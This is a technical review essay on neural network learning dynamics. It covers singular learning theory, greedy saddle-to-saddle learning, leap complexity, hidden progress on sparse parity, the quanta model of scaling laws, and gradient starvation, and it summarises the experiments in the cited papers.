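In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry discuss an informal argument that links degeneracy to program length. If a function needs only 100 bits of a 1,000-bit program and the machine ignores the rest, 2⁹⁰⁰ programs of that length compute it, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ for a function that needs 900 bits. Lucius proposes that network weights behave similarly, so that functions with fewer details to specify fill exponentially more of the space of weights.

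*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) makes part of this link exact using a two-part code, in which λ indicates how finely one needs to round the weights. With n examples, a weight that the data determine in the ordinary way needs a precision of about 1/√n, which takes ½ log₂ n bits, or about 10 bits for a million examples, while a weight that has no effect needs no bits. The paper proves that if the network can match the true distribution exactly, some two-part code has a length that exceeds the ideal by λ log n plus smaller terms.

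In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) connect λ to the universal prior. They construct one program that imitates a Bayesian learner for a given model and conclude that the data's code length under the universal prior is at most nL + λ log n, plus smaller terms that include a constant for describing the model itself. The result requires a computable model that never assigns a probability too close to zero.

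Under this bound, a low λ guarantees a short code for the data, but data with a short program may still require a network with a high λ. The λ log n term also grows with the number of examples n, whereas the formula (a + b) mod 113 takes the same number of bits for a thousand examples as for a million.

In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani embed computer programs in a continuous space by letting the machine that runs a program occasionally misread its code. λ then depends on which misreadings change the output. Two programs that compute the same function can have different values of λ, so the posterior can give one mechanism more weight than another. A learner that compared only outputs could not distinguish them. All the programs in this set-up have codes of the same length, so length can't explain the differences in λ.

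In one example, a program corrects errors while it runs, so small misreadings often leave its output intact and the upper bound on λ falls. Error correction normally makes a program longer, so a low λ reflects robustness, which can come from either brevity or redundancy. A network of overlapping heuristics might therefore have a low λ too, if the others still produce the right answer when one goes wrong.

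### Does gradient descent follow the posterior?

A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all settings of the weights, while gradient descent follows a single path. The n in the free energy is also a number of examples, whereas many training runs reuse a fixed dataset for thousands of epochs. Hoogland et al. and Carroll et al. treat training time as analogous to n. Carroll et al. suppose that some as yet unknown principle involving both loss and λ governs training.

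Two arguments support the analogy. Cullen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size can approximate random sampling from a Bayesian posterior, because the small batches add noise. They concede that a complete theoretical connection is missing. Chen and colleagues argue that the same special points of the loss, such as the polygons, shape both the posterior and the path of training. They propose that every transition seen in training has a counterpart in the posterior, but that a transition in the posterior need not occur in training. They could not establish a counterpart for two of the transitions they observed.

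Even this weaker hypothesis leaves C4 open, because training may not be able to reach the solution with the lowest free energy. This is Dmitry's main objection in the discussion with Lucius. Dmitry argues that training favours the most efficient solution among small modifications of the network's current one, so a chain of learnable steps must connect an ordinary starting point to the final algorithm. Dmitry's example is parity, for which gradient descent provably cannot find the most efficient solution, although a network that had already learned some logic might reach a less efficient one by a longer route. Lucius accepts the point and describes the volume argument as a simplified first approximation. Dmitry expects that many of the general solutions training does find will be more modular than the optimal ones.

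## Greedy learning: why partial solutions come first

Gradient descent reaches a solution through small changes that each lower the loss. Parts that are useful by themselves should therefore form first, whether or not they belong to the most compact solution. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* (2023) argues on these grounds that training tends to produce combinations of shallow circuits and heuristics. Training may miss a simpler algorithm that doesn't split into separately useful parts.

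### Finding a solution in two halves

A solution takes fewer guesses to find if part of it lowers the loss by itself. If a solution needs 20 weights, each with two possible settings and only one of them right, guessing all 20 at once takes about 2²⁰ tries, or a million. If ten of the weights lower the loss by themselves, a learner can find those ten, keep them and then search for the other ten, which takes about 2 × 2¹⁰ tries, or 2,000. A solution with only 15 weights that must all be guessed at once takes about 33,000 tries, so a shorter solution can be harder to find than a longer one that can be found in parts.

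Gradient descent doesn't guess at random, so the count is only an analogy. The post also concedes that the difficulty of learning a circuit depends on the shape of the loss around it as well as the number of weights.

One prediction is that if two methods for the same task are about equally complex, a network will learn both, at least in part. The researchers tested this on images that combined a handwritten digit with a pattern, either of which was enough to determine the label. The network learned to use both at similar rates. When the researchers shifted the weights so that only one circuit still worked, the loss was roughly ten times higher than with both.

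The post explains this with a calculation. Suppose each of two circuits assigns probability 1 to the right label on 90% of images and equal probability to ten labels on the rest, and the images they fail on are independent. One circuit alone has a loss of 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23. With both, only 1% of images remain uncertain, so the loss is about 0.023. Two circuits that look redundant can therefore correct each other's errors, and gradient descent can lower the loss further by building both.

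Modular addition fits the argument less well. The network's circles formed one after another, but two or three often appeared almost together. According to the post, such pairs would be unlikely if training were a pure greedy search that found each circuit independently. Greedy learning doesn't rule out long procedures, because later circuits can use the outputs of earlier ones.

### From one saddle point to the next

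A more exact theory starts from the shape of the loss. At a saddle point, the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions. A network with all its weights at zero is typically at such a point, so training from very small random weights starts near one. The loss stays on a long plateau until the network escapes the saddle, then drops suddenly and levels off again near another. Researchers call this process saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

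Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, trace these saddles to smaller networks inside the large one. If a network with one hidden neuron is at its best solution and gains a second neuron with all its weights at zero, the output stays the same. The gradient also stays zero, because each of the new neuron's weights can affect the output only if the others are non-zero. This point is usually a saddle for the larger network. When training escapes it, the network tends to start using one or a few new units at a time. A unit can be a neuron, an image filter or an attention head (the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens). "Simple" here means using few units, which is a different measure from description length.

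Zhang and colleagues identify two reasons why units or patterns emerge at different times. In a linear network, each pattern in the data grows exponentially at a rate set by its strength. If two patterns start at 0.001 and one is twice as strong, the weaker one is only at about 0.03 when the stronger one reaches 1. In a simplified attention layer, a unit's growth rate is closer to the square of its current size, so the largest unit increases its lead over the others. If the growth rate equals size squared, a unit that starts at 0.005 is still just below 0.01 when a unit that starts at 0.01 reaches 1.

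The simulations were consistent with both mechanisms. Making all the patterns equally strong removed every plateau except the first in linear networks, but only shortened the plateaus in attention layers. Adding attention heads also shortened them, because with more heads the largest starting values lie closer together. Similarly close starting values might explain why circles for modular addition sometimes form in pairs.

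Networks with large random starting weights generally don't learn in steps, and networks with the S-shaped tanh function probably don't either. The analysis of the dynamics covers two-layer networks. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), the whole course of training in deeper networks is still an open problem, but there are partial results for the first escape. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* finds that a single pattern dominates the deeper layers along the best escape route, and in layer 16 it is at least twice as strong as any other. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) finds that in a small attention model, other weights align to a single pattern first, while the weights that control attention stay close to their tiny starting values.

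### A general algorithm learned piece by piece

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, turn this account into a procedure that predicts which feature a two-layer network will learn next:

1. Every neuron starts dormant, with tiny weights. Each one turns towards whatever correlates best with the remaining error.
2. The first neuron to grow large becomes active.
3. The active neurons jointly adjust to minimise the loss, which leaves a new remaining error for the dormant ones.

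This procedure provably matches gradient descent with very small steps in one simple type of linear network, as the starting weights shrink to zero. For other networks, the evidence comes from simulations and partial proofs.

They applied it to modular addition, using a network that squares its inputs and encoding each number as a shifted copy of one fixed wave pattern. The network learned the pattern's frequencies one at a time, strongest first. In an example with a modulus of 20, the three frequencies had strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. Learning a frequency reduces the loss in proportion to the square of its strength, so the first removed 76% of the loss, the second 19% and the third 5%.

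The general algorithm for modular addition is thus a set of separately useful pieces, so the greedy argument gives no reason to expect heuristics instead. However, Kunin and colleagues trained on every pair of inputs, so the circle procedure did not have to compete with stored answers, which it must do in grokking.

### Staircases and leaps

How much do helpful parts speed up learning? Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, studied functions of d inputs, each either 1 or −1, in which only a few inputs matter and the network has to discover which. One example is the staircase

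z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄.

Once the network has found z₁, the second term makes z₂ easy to find, and so on. A target made of the last term alone, z₁z₂z₃z₄, depends on the same four inputs but has no simpler terms that let the network find them one at a time.

Their measure of difficulty is the leap. Put the terms of the function in the order that keeps the steps as small as possible, and count how many new inputs each term introduces. The leap is the largest of these counts. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a function with leap k takes about d^(k − 1) training steps, or about d steps if k is 1, when every step uses a fresh example. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this gives:

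| Function to learn | Leap | Steps | Steps with 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1 | d | 100 |
| z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 2 | d | 100 |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | d³ | 1,000,000 |
| z₅ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | d³ | 1,000,000 |

The product alone has the shortest formula in the table, but it takes about 10,000 times as many steps to learn as the staircase. The last row shows that an easy term helps only if it shares inputs with the hard one.

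The exponent comes from the strength of the signal. At the start of training, the gradient's correlation with a product of k of the d inputs is about d^(−(k − 1)/2). For four inputs out of 100, this is 0.001. Detecting a signal of that size in noise of size 1 takes about 1/0.001², or one million, examples.

Abbe and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks trained one layer at a time on some functions of normally distributed inputs. In a simulation without these restrictions on training, a network with 100 inputs learned the four terms of a function in the expected order, with a plateau before each leap.

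### Hidden progress on sparse parity

The product z₁z₂z₃z₄ is an example of sparse parity, in which the label depends on whether the number of −1s among a few hidden inputs is even or odd. A rule that uses only three of the four relevant inputs matches the label half the time, which is no better than chance. If training could only add parts that improve predictions on their own, it would have no first part to add.

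Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found that many kinds of small network learn this task anyway. They used strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which two to four mattered. For each of 15 network designs, and for every batch size and type of starting weights they tried, at least a fifth of the runs at some learning rate succeeded within 100,000 steps. Accuracy usually stayed near chance for most of the run, then rose abruptly.

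Training made gradual progress during the plateau. A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of a million runs did. Runs with the same starting weights finished at similar times even when they saw different examples.

For example, suppose a network receives five inputs, each 1 or −1, and the label is x₁x₂. A ReLU neuron with all its weights at 1 is active when most of the inputs are 1. Slightly increasing its weight on x₁ adds a multiple of x₁ to the output whenever the neuron is active, which helps if the label times x₁ is positive on average in those cases. The label times x₁ equals x₂, which is usually 1 when most inputs are 1. Its average is 3/16, counting the inactive cases as zero. For the irrelevant input x₃, the corresponding average is that of x₁x₂x₃, which is −1/16. The gradient on the weights for x₁ and x₂ is therefore three times as large in magnitude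 as on the weights for the irrelevant inputs, although neither x₁ nor x₂ predicts the label by itself.

Training amplifies this difference step by step, long before accuracy improves. Barak and colleagues detected this progress by measuring the largest change in any weight from its starting value. In another of their experiments, a deep network solved parity almost perfectly when all its layers were trained together, but did no better than chance when they were trained one at a time. An early layer can therefore be useful because of how later layers use its output.

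This refutes the strictest form of A2, the premise that a narrow rule lowers the loss at once while a fragment of a general procedure often does not. Gradient descent can assemble fragments whose effect on the loss is too small to notice. But the leap estimate still applies, and it implies that larger cases are infeasible. The estimate is about 27,000 steps for 30 inputs with four hidden ones, roughly the number of possible sets of four, and 10²⁷ steps for 1,000 inputs with ten hidden ones.

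Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, looked for the same kind of progress in transformers trained on ten algorithmic tasks, including binary addition and graph search. On six of the tasks, the loss barely improved over a wide range of training budgets and then fell rapidly. This delay was not grokking, because no example appeared twice in training. They trained linear classifiers to read intermediate results, such as carry bits, from the network's internal values, and could read several of these "quiet features" while the loss was still flat.

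Removing the direction that encoded the carry in 16-bit addition raised the loss from less than a billionth to 0.03, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. The carry was clearly part of a working procedure. Removing another quiet feature, a bit copied from the first number, made no difference at that length. Many quiet features became harder to read after the loss fell. The larger runs may have switched to other representations, but Naidu and colleagues did not investigate this.

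### Simple statistics before complex ones

Researchers have also looked for a greedy order in networks trained on ordinary images and text. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) edited photographs so that their average pixel values and the correlations between pixels matched those of another class, though a person would still recognise the original object. After about 1,000 training steps, one type of image network put more than 40% of the edited pictures in the new class; guessing would have put 10% there. Later in training, the networks largely stopped making this error.

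Pythia language models were tested on artificial text that matched real text only in the frequencies of single tokens or of neighbouring pairs. They got good at predicting the single-token text first and the pair text second. Both abilities peaked within the first few hundred training steps and then declined. They recovered later, probably because the models had learned to infer a text's statistics from the text itself.

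Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, extended the test to combinations of more tokens. They made artificial copies of a collection of Wikipedia articles, and each copy kept only interactions among a limited number of tokens. A transformer trained on the real articles improved about equally on all the copies for about the first 20 epochs. After about 60 epochs, it stopped improving on the simpler copies but kept improving on the most complex one.

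In a controlled version, the data contained interactions among four tokens. The loss of a three-layer model plateaued at the lowest value achievable with interactions between two tokens, then at the lowest achievable with interactions among three. The layers changed in order from last to first. With all the weights near zero, the first layer can affect the output only through the last layer, so it has almost no gradient until the last layer has learned something.

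Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found the same pattern across more than 1,400 saved versions of language models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, including two designs that are not transformers. As training went on, every model's predictions followed the statistics of longer and longer word sequences. Three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' word probabilities: a word's frequency, its probability given the preceding few words, and its similarity in meaning to the context.

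A model with an excellent general procedure would also give common words high probabilities, so that figure doesn't mean the models consist of 98% heuristics. The remaining variation may also include the cases where such a procedure matters most.

### Stepping stones or obstacles

Early rules can be stepping stones. The term z₁z₂ reduces the number of steps needed to learn z₁z₂z₃z₄ from about d³ to d, and the last layer in the controlled experiment had to learn pairs before the other layers could learn triples. In both cases, the later part needs something the earlier part has already found. A heuristic that shares nothing with the general algorithm, like the term z₅ in the table, doesn't help in this way.

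Unlike the image networks, large language models may keep their early rules. Late in training, the smaller Pythia models again got worse at the artificial pair text, but the larger ones did not. Belrose and colleagues speculate that larger models have enough capacity to keep early features alongside the more sophisticated ones they learn later. If so, the larger models accumulate features, even if some of the later ones are general algorithms.

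Early solutions can also delay later ones. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes a simplified attention layer in which each subset of the learnable patterns has its own family of points where training can stall, so ten patterns give 1,024 families. The paper suggests that weakening the preference for easy features could help a model leave the early points sooner. In some networks, early features may block later ones altogether.

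In Kunin and colleagues' procedure, an active neuron can become dormant again, so greedy learning can drop an early rule without weight decay. Suppose the target is x₁ + x₂, where the two inputs are independent and each has variance 1. A third input, x₃, equals 0.6(x₁ + x₂) plus enough independent noise to give it the same variance. The model is a weighted sum of the three inputs, with each coefficient stored as a product of two trainable numbers. The covariance with the target is 1.2 for x₃ and 1 for each of the others, so the coefficient of x₃ grows first, to 1.2. The noise in x₃ leaves an error that still correlates with x₁ and x₂, so their coefficients grow next. The best fit is now x₁ + x₂ alone, so the coefficient of x₃ returns to zero.

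Without the noise, x₃ would be an exact multiple of x₁ + x₂. The model would fit the training data perfectly with x₃ alone, and no error would remain for gradient descent to reduce by using x₁ and x₂.

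## The quanta model: skills learned one by one in order of use

In small networks, the parts that lower the loss soonest tend to form first. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, apply a similar idea to whole language models. They propose that a model consists of many separate skills and facts, which it learns roughly in order of how often they are used. They call each skill or fact a quantum (plural quanta), after Max Planck's assumption that energy comes in discrete chunks. The proposal would explain why the average loss of language models falls smoothly with scale while particular abilities seem to appear suddenly.

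### Four premises and a scaling law

The model rests on four premises:

1. Predicting text breaks down into a list of quanta, such as recalling a fact or carrying out an algorithm.
2. A network has either learned a quantum or not, and its loss depends only on which quanta it has learned.
3. Some quanta lower the loss more than others because more of the text calls for them. Well-trained networks learn the most useful ones first, so a larger network or a longer run gets further down the same list.
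4. Use follows a power law. The kth quantum helps on a share of examples proportional to k^−(α + 1), where α is a positive constant.

The fourth premise concerns the data, not the network. Word frequencies follow a similar law, and *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives the scaling of language models from that law under further assumptions.

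Suppose that each example needs only one quantum, and that learning it lowers the loss on that example from b to a. After the network has learned the first n quanta, its average loss is a plus (b − a) times the share of examples that need a later quantum. That share is proportional to the sum of k^−(α + 1) over all k above n, which is approximately the integral of the same expression from n to infinity, n^−α/α. The reducible loss, the part above a, therefore falls as n^−α.

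With α = 0.5, halving the reducible loss takes four times as many skills, and quartering it takes sixteen times as many. The model still learns each skill abruptly, but only about one example in 83,000 depends on the thousandth skill, so the loss curve averaged over all examples looks smooth.

If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, the number of quanta is proportional to the size of the network, and the loss falls as a power of size with the same exponent α. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum, the number it can learn from D training examples is proportional to D^(1/(α + 1)), because later quanta appear in fewer examples. The exponent for data is then α/(α + 1). With α = 0.5, halving the reducible loss takes four times the weights but eight times the data.

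### Five hundred parity problems

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on an artificial task designed to satisfy the first and last premises. Multitask sparse parity combines 500 separate parity problems. Each input has 500 control bits, exactly one of which is on, and 100 random task bits. The control bit that is on selects the problem, and each problem is to find the parity of three particular task bits. The problems' frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4, so the first comes up about 630 times as often as the hundredth.

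They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. The loss on each problem showed the plateau and sudden drop typical of sparse parity, but the drops came at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly. Networks solved more of the problems when they were larger or had more training data, roughly in order from most to least frequent. The results were noisier when network size was the limit, possibly because the random starting weights influenced which problems a network learned.

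So hundreds of sudden improvements can add up to a smooth power law, but the evidence that language is built this way is much less clear.

### Single tokens in language models

For language, Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion weights (not counting embeddings) on about 10 million individual tokens. Excluding the largest model, which did not fit the trend, the average loss fell as a power law in the number of weights, with an exponent of about 0.083. At that rate, halving the loss would take about 4,200 times as many weights.

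On some tokens, the loss dropped sharply between one model size and the next. Michaud and colleagues call these tokens monogenic, a term borrowed from genetics, meaning that one quantum determines the prediction. On most tokens, the loss fell at several sizes. They call these polygenic, meaning that several quanta each help a little. Every problem in the parity task was monogenic.

They then tried to find the quanta directly. The gradient of the loss on a token shows which weights would change that prediction, so two tokens that rely on the same part of the network should have similar gradients. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted correctly and confidently, and sorted them into 400 clusters by the angle between their gradients. Many clusters made sense, such as one in which the model continued a numbered sequence, whichever number came next. In most clusters the model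 predicted the same token each time, though usually for a coherent reason.

If clusters correspond to quanta, their sizes should follow the power law too. The scaling exponent implies a slope of −1.08 between size and rank on logarithmic axes, and Michaud and colleagues measured −1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the agreement is weak evidence. The clusters were also built from tokens the model predicted confidently, which have almost no loss. Most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, so the clusters describe the part of the model's behaviour that contributes least to the scaling law they are meant to explain.

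### Which jumps are real?

In a January 2026 essay reassessing the hypothesis, Michaud raised the concern that random seeds can produce apparent jumps. Suppose the chance of learning some skill rises steadily from 10% in the smallest model to 90% in the largest. With one training run per size, the performance curve will usually jump somewhere, even though no size is a threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found this kind of variation in networks trained on addition. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could handle longer sums than those in training and a group that did badly. The same ability can seem to appear suddenly or gradually, depending on which seed one follows from size to size.

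This is evidence against sharp thresholds in model size, but not against sudden learning within a training run, for which there is now better evidence. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined ten runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. On a simple repetition task, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one saved version and the next. The jump came at widely different steps for different seeds, and some of the smaller models never learned the task. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

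At the jumps, some attention heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to picking out particular tokens. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns of the 16 most important heads into the version of the model saved just before the jump, that version recovered most of the ability. The jumps are therefore unlikely to be just noise in the loss. Several heads had to change together, so the unit that appears suddenly may be a combination of parts.

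Smooth curves are harder to interpret. A proponent of the quanta hypothesis can attribute a token's smooth curve to many skills and a sharp one to a single skill, so no shape of curve would contradict the hypothesis. Michaud concedes in his essay that no clean test would falsify it, and falls back on a weak version. The power law does not settle the issue either, because *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the exponent for data from measured statistics of text, including how fast the correlation between tokens fades with distance, without any list of skills.

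### Skills that compete

The essay also revises the scaling exponents. The original model assumes that a skill used a tenth as often takes ten times as long to learn, because it contributes a tenth of the gradient. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a network on two independent parity problems, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer problem took only about twice as long to learn, and performance on it started to improve rapidly just as the network finished learning the more frequent one. They call this the Domino effect.

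They trace this one-by-one learning to the optimiser. Language models are usually trained with Adam, which adjusts the size of each weight's update according to recent gradients. An extreme version of Adam moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient to choose the direction. As long as the frequent skill has a much larger gradient, it determines nearly all the signs, and the rare skill makes almost no progress. Once the network has learned the frequent skill, that gradient vanishes and the rare skill gets the full update.

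If skills arrive one at a time, at equal intervals, the loss falls as a power of training steps, with exponent α instead of α/(α + 1). For DeepMind's Chinchilla language models, the fitted exponent for network size was 0.34. The original quanta model would then predict an exponent of 0.25 for data, and the Domino version 0.34. DeepMind's own fit gave 0.28, which is closer to the original model's prediction, but a later reanalysis of the same results gave 0.37, which is closer to the Domino version's. In multitask sparse parity, the best Adam settings gave exponents between the two predictions.

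The original model also treats network size and data as separate limits, and the scarcer one sets the number of quanta. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a law of this kind, taken from Michaud's essay, on models with 72 million to 1.4 billion weights, trained repeatedly on up to 400 million tokens. A softened version, in which the limits blend into each other, fitted better than either the original or the standard law, which adds one term for size and one for data. Extra data helped large models more than small ones, as one would expect if small models run out of capacity first, whereas the standard law predicts that it would help both equally.

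### Skills built from other skills

Ordering skills by use alone ignores how some skills depend on others. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) changed the parity task so that several control bits could be on at once. With four on, the network had to find the parity of the 16 task bits, out of 64, that belonged to the four corresponding problems. They trained 40 networks with two hidden layers on the four separate problems and the combined one, and 27 learned the combined problem within two billion examples. When they trained the networks on the combined problem alone, none of the 40 learned it.

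This is a stronger form of the staircase effect. By Abbe and colleagues' estimate, learning a 16-bit parity among 64 bits directly would take roughly 10²⁷ steps. A network that has already learned the four parts only has to find the parity of four intermediate answers. Networks with one hidden layer, which have less room to build one result on another, succeeded in 19 of 40 runs and took much longer.

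A control experiment in *Physics of Skill Learning* supports the same explanation. A network learned two parities of two bits each and, almost immediately afterwards, the parity of all four bits. When Liu and colleagues replaced the last task with a parity of four unrelated bits, the network took much longer to learn it. The earlier skills therefore helped the network learn the later one, rather than just preceding it.

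In language models the order is less strict. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked 91 simple tasks through the training of models with 410 million to 13 billion weights. Some tasks combined others, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", which requires adding an ending and capitalising. They recorded when each model first reached 80% accuracy on each task. The order was similar across models, even those trained on different data, with rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.93 (average 0.81). Copying came first, then changes of case, then word endings, with translation later. The agreement dropped substantially when they measured progress relative to each model's own best score.

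In 54 of 76 cases, a chained task emerged no earlier than its parts. In 19 it emerged before one of them, and in 3 before both. Some of these exceptions may come from noisy scores or from the gap of about 20 billion tokens between saved versions of the model. But a model also need not solve a chained task using the steps its designers combined. It can learn "RUNNING" as a familiar string, for example, without first learning to capitalise arbitrary words.

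The stable order is compatible with the random timing that Baherwani and colleagues found. If copying is far easier than translation, the time at which each is learned can vary widely between seeds without changing their order. Chance has more influence on the order when skills are equally frequent and equally difficult. In one of Baherwani and colleagues' artificial tasks, a transformer had to learn 16 parities that came up equally often, and the order in which it learned them varied between seeds.

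### What would make a network merge related quanta?

A quantum can itself be a compact algorithm. Each of the 500 parity problems has a short exact rule, and the definition of a quantum covers both stored facts and general procedures. The quanta model therefore supports the view that networks accumulate many parts, but not that the parts are shallow. The model also doesn't define how large a quantum is. Addition could be one quantum or dozens, each a range or remainder rule like those that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B. Under the original premises, scaling only adds quanta, so it would not merge those dozens of rules into a single algorithm.

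*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) offers a way to think about when gradient descent should favour one shared rule. The weights move towards a quantum only in response to the examples that need it, so progress is proportional to p, the share of such examples. The time to learn the quantum is proportional to κ/p, where κ is its conditional complexity, defined as how far the weights have to move divided by how strongly the relevant examples push them. This complexity depends on what the network has already learned. Computing x⁸ from scratch is hard, but a network that can already square numbers only has to do so three times in a row. The network next learns the available quantum with the largest p/κ.

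They tested this with pairs of tasks in which the "child" task's answer combined the "parent" task's answer with a further parity. When the child appeared about 1.1 times as often as the parent, networks learned the parents first and could then build on them. When it appeared five times as often, they learned most of the children first, by a direct route. The two cases differed only in the mix of examples. Minniti and colleagues inferred reuse from the order of learning and the shape of the loss curves, and did not trace the mechanism inside these networks.

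The formula also gives a rough condition for merging. Suppose a model can learn either a separate narrow rule for each of many related tasks, all equally hard, or one shared rule that covers them all. If there are m equally common tasks, the model learns the shared rule first if it is less than m times as hard as a narrow one. When task frequencies follow a power law, the condition is stricter for the most common tasks. With α = 0.5, the most common task accounts for 38% of all use, so the shared rule comes before that task's narrow rule only if it is less than 2.6 times as hard.

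Once the network has narrow rules for the ten most common tasks, however, the remaining tasks together come up more than 22 times as often as the next one alone. The next rule it learned would then be a shared one, even if that rule were 20 times as hard as a narrow one. On these assumptions, the network would end up with special rules for common cases and a general rule for rare ones. The general rule would also cover the common cases, but nothing in the formula would remove the special rules afterwards. Weight decay might remove them. Limited capacity is also a reason to remove them, because merging two quanta would free weights for another, but this reason weakens as the network grows and the next quantum on the list is worth less.

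Architecture also affects how easily a network can reuse what it learns. Liu, Liu and colleagues trained a fully connected network to square two numbers at once, one of which was zero 99% of the time. It learned to square one number and then the other, although the function is the same. Such a network can't run the same neurons separately on both numbers, so it has to learn squaring twice. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text, which makes such reuse easier.

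However, two skills can share neurons without sharing a rule. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark trained networks on two unrelated families of parity problems, then removed neurons to keep only the ability to solve one family. After a little retraining, the networks could often still partly solve the other family, because both abilities relied on the same neurons. The overlap varied a lot between seeds.

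Minniti and colleagues' clearest example of a model missing a general rule is a transformer they trained to write out numbers in English. After training on 300 numbers, it got 84.9% of a balanced test set right, but only 61.7% of numbers with zeros in the middle, such as 3002. They then wrote a short program for the task, divided it into 20 reusable steps and trained a separate model with that structure. When they added the separate model's intermediate results as training targets, the same transformer reached 94.7% overall and 89.0% on the numbers with zeros in the middle. It therefore had enough capacity for the more general procedure, but had not learned it from the 300 answers alone.

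## Why heuristics can survive once the loss is low

The argument that gradient descent favours accumulating heuristics depends partly on A3, the premise that the gradient shrinks once existing rules get most answers right. For the cross-entropy loss, we can calculate how quickly it shrinks.

### How the signal fades

When there are only two possible answers, an example's loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the right logit minus the wrong one. The loss falls at a rate of 1/(1 + e^m) as the margin rises, and this rate scales the example's contribution to the gradient on the weights.

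| Margin | Probability of the right answer | Push |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 |

The gradient on a weight sums, over all examples, each example's push times the weight's effect on that example's margin. An example's push is the same whichever rule the weight belongs to. Heuristics that raise an example's margin from 0 to 10 therefore cut its contribution to the gradient on any better rule's weights about 11,000-fold, even if that rule has not started to form. Training also slows down. If a margin grows at a rate equal to its push, it takes about 150 units of time to go from 0 to 5 and another 22,000 to reach 10.

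The Adam optimiser partly offsets this by enlarging the updates of weights whose recent gradients were small. The adjustment helps a single task inside a large model less, because the same weights also receive gradients from other text, and Adam scales the combined gradient.

### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a case in which two features both identify a class but one appears in more of the examples. The network learns the rarer feature more slowly because learning the common one has already shrunk the gradient from the examples that contain both.

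The same thing happens when one feature is merely stronger. Suppose every training example contains two features that each predict the label perfectly, and a linear model's margin is 3w₁ + w₂, with both weights starting at zero. The gradient on w₁ is always three times the gradient on w₂, and each unit of w₁ adds three times as much to the margin, so the strong feature supplies nine tenths of the margin. In the time the weak feature would need to build a margin of 5 by itself, the two together reach 7.3, of which the weak feature supplies 0.7. If a new example lacks the strong feature, its margin is only that 0.7.

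In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) defined one feature as starving another if making the first stronger lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that when two features are slightly coupled, the stronger starves the weaker in a two-class network so wide that its internal features barely change during training. The theorem describes the end point of training with weight decay, so further training would not remove the effect.

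In one illustration, a ReLU network with 500 hidden units was trained to separate two crescent-shaped classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly opened a gap of 0.1 between the classes, and the network then learned a nearly straight boundary that lay close to the data and made almost no use of the vertical coordinate. Longer training did not restore the curve, and neither did weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), Adam or a different architecture.

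The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the penalty on squared weights with a penalty on squared logits. With a coefficient of 0.01, raising a margin beyond about 3.4 increases the penalty by more than it reduces the cross-entropy. The network then gains little from becoming more confident on easy examples. The total loss is lowest when every example has the same margin, which usually takes more than one feature. Spectral decoupling restored the curved boundary. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it left ordinary accuracy at about 93% but raised accuracy on slightly perturbed images from 30.1% to 67.7%.

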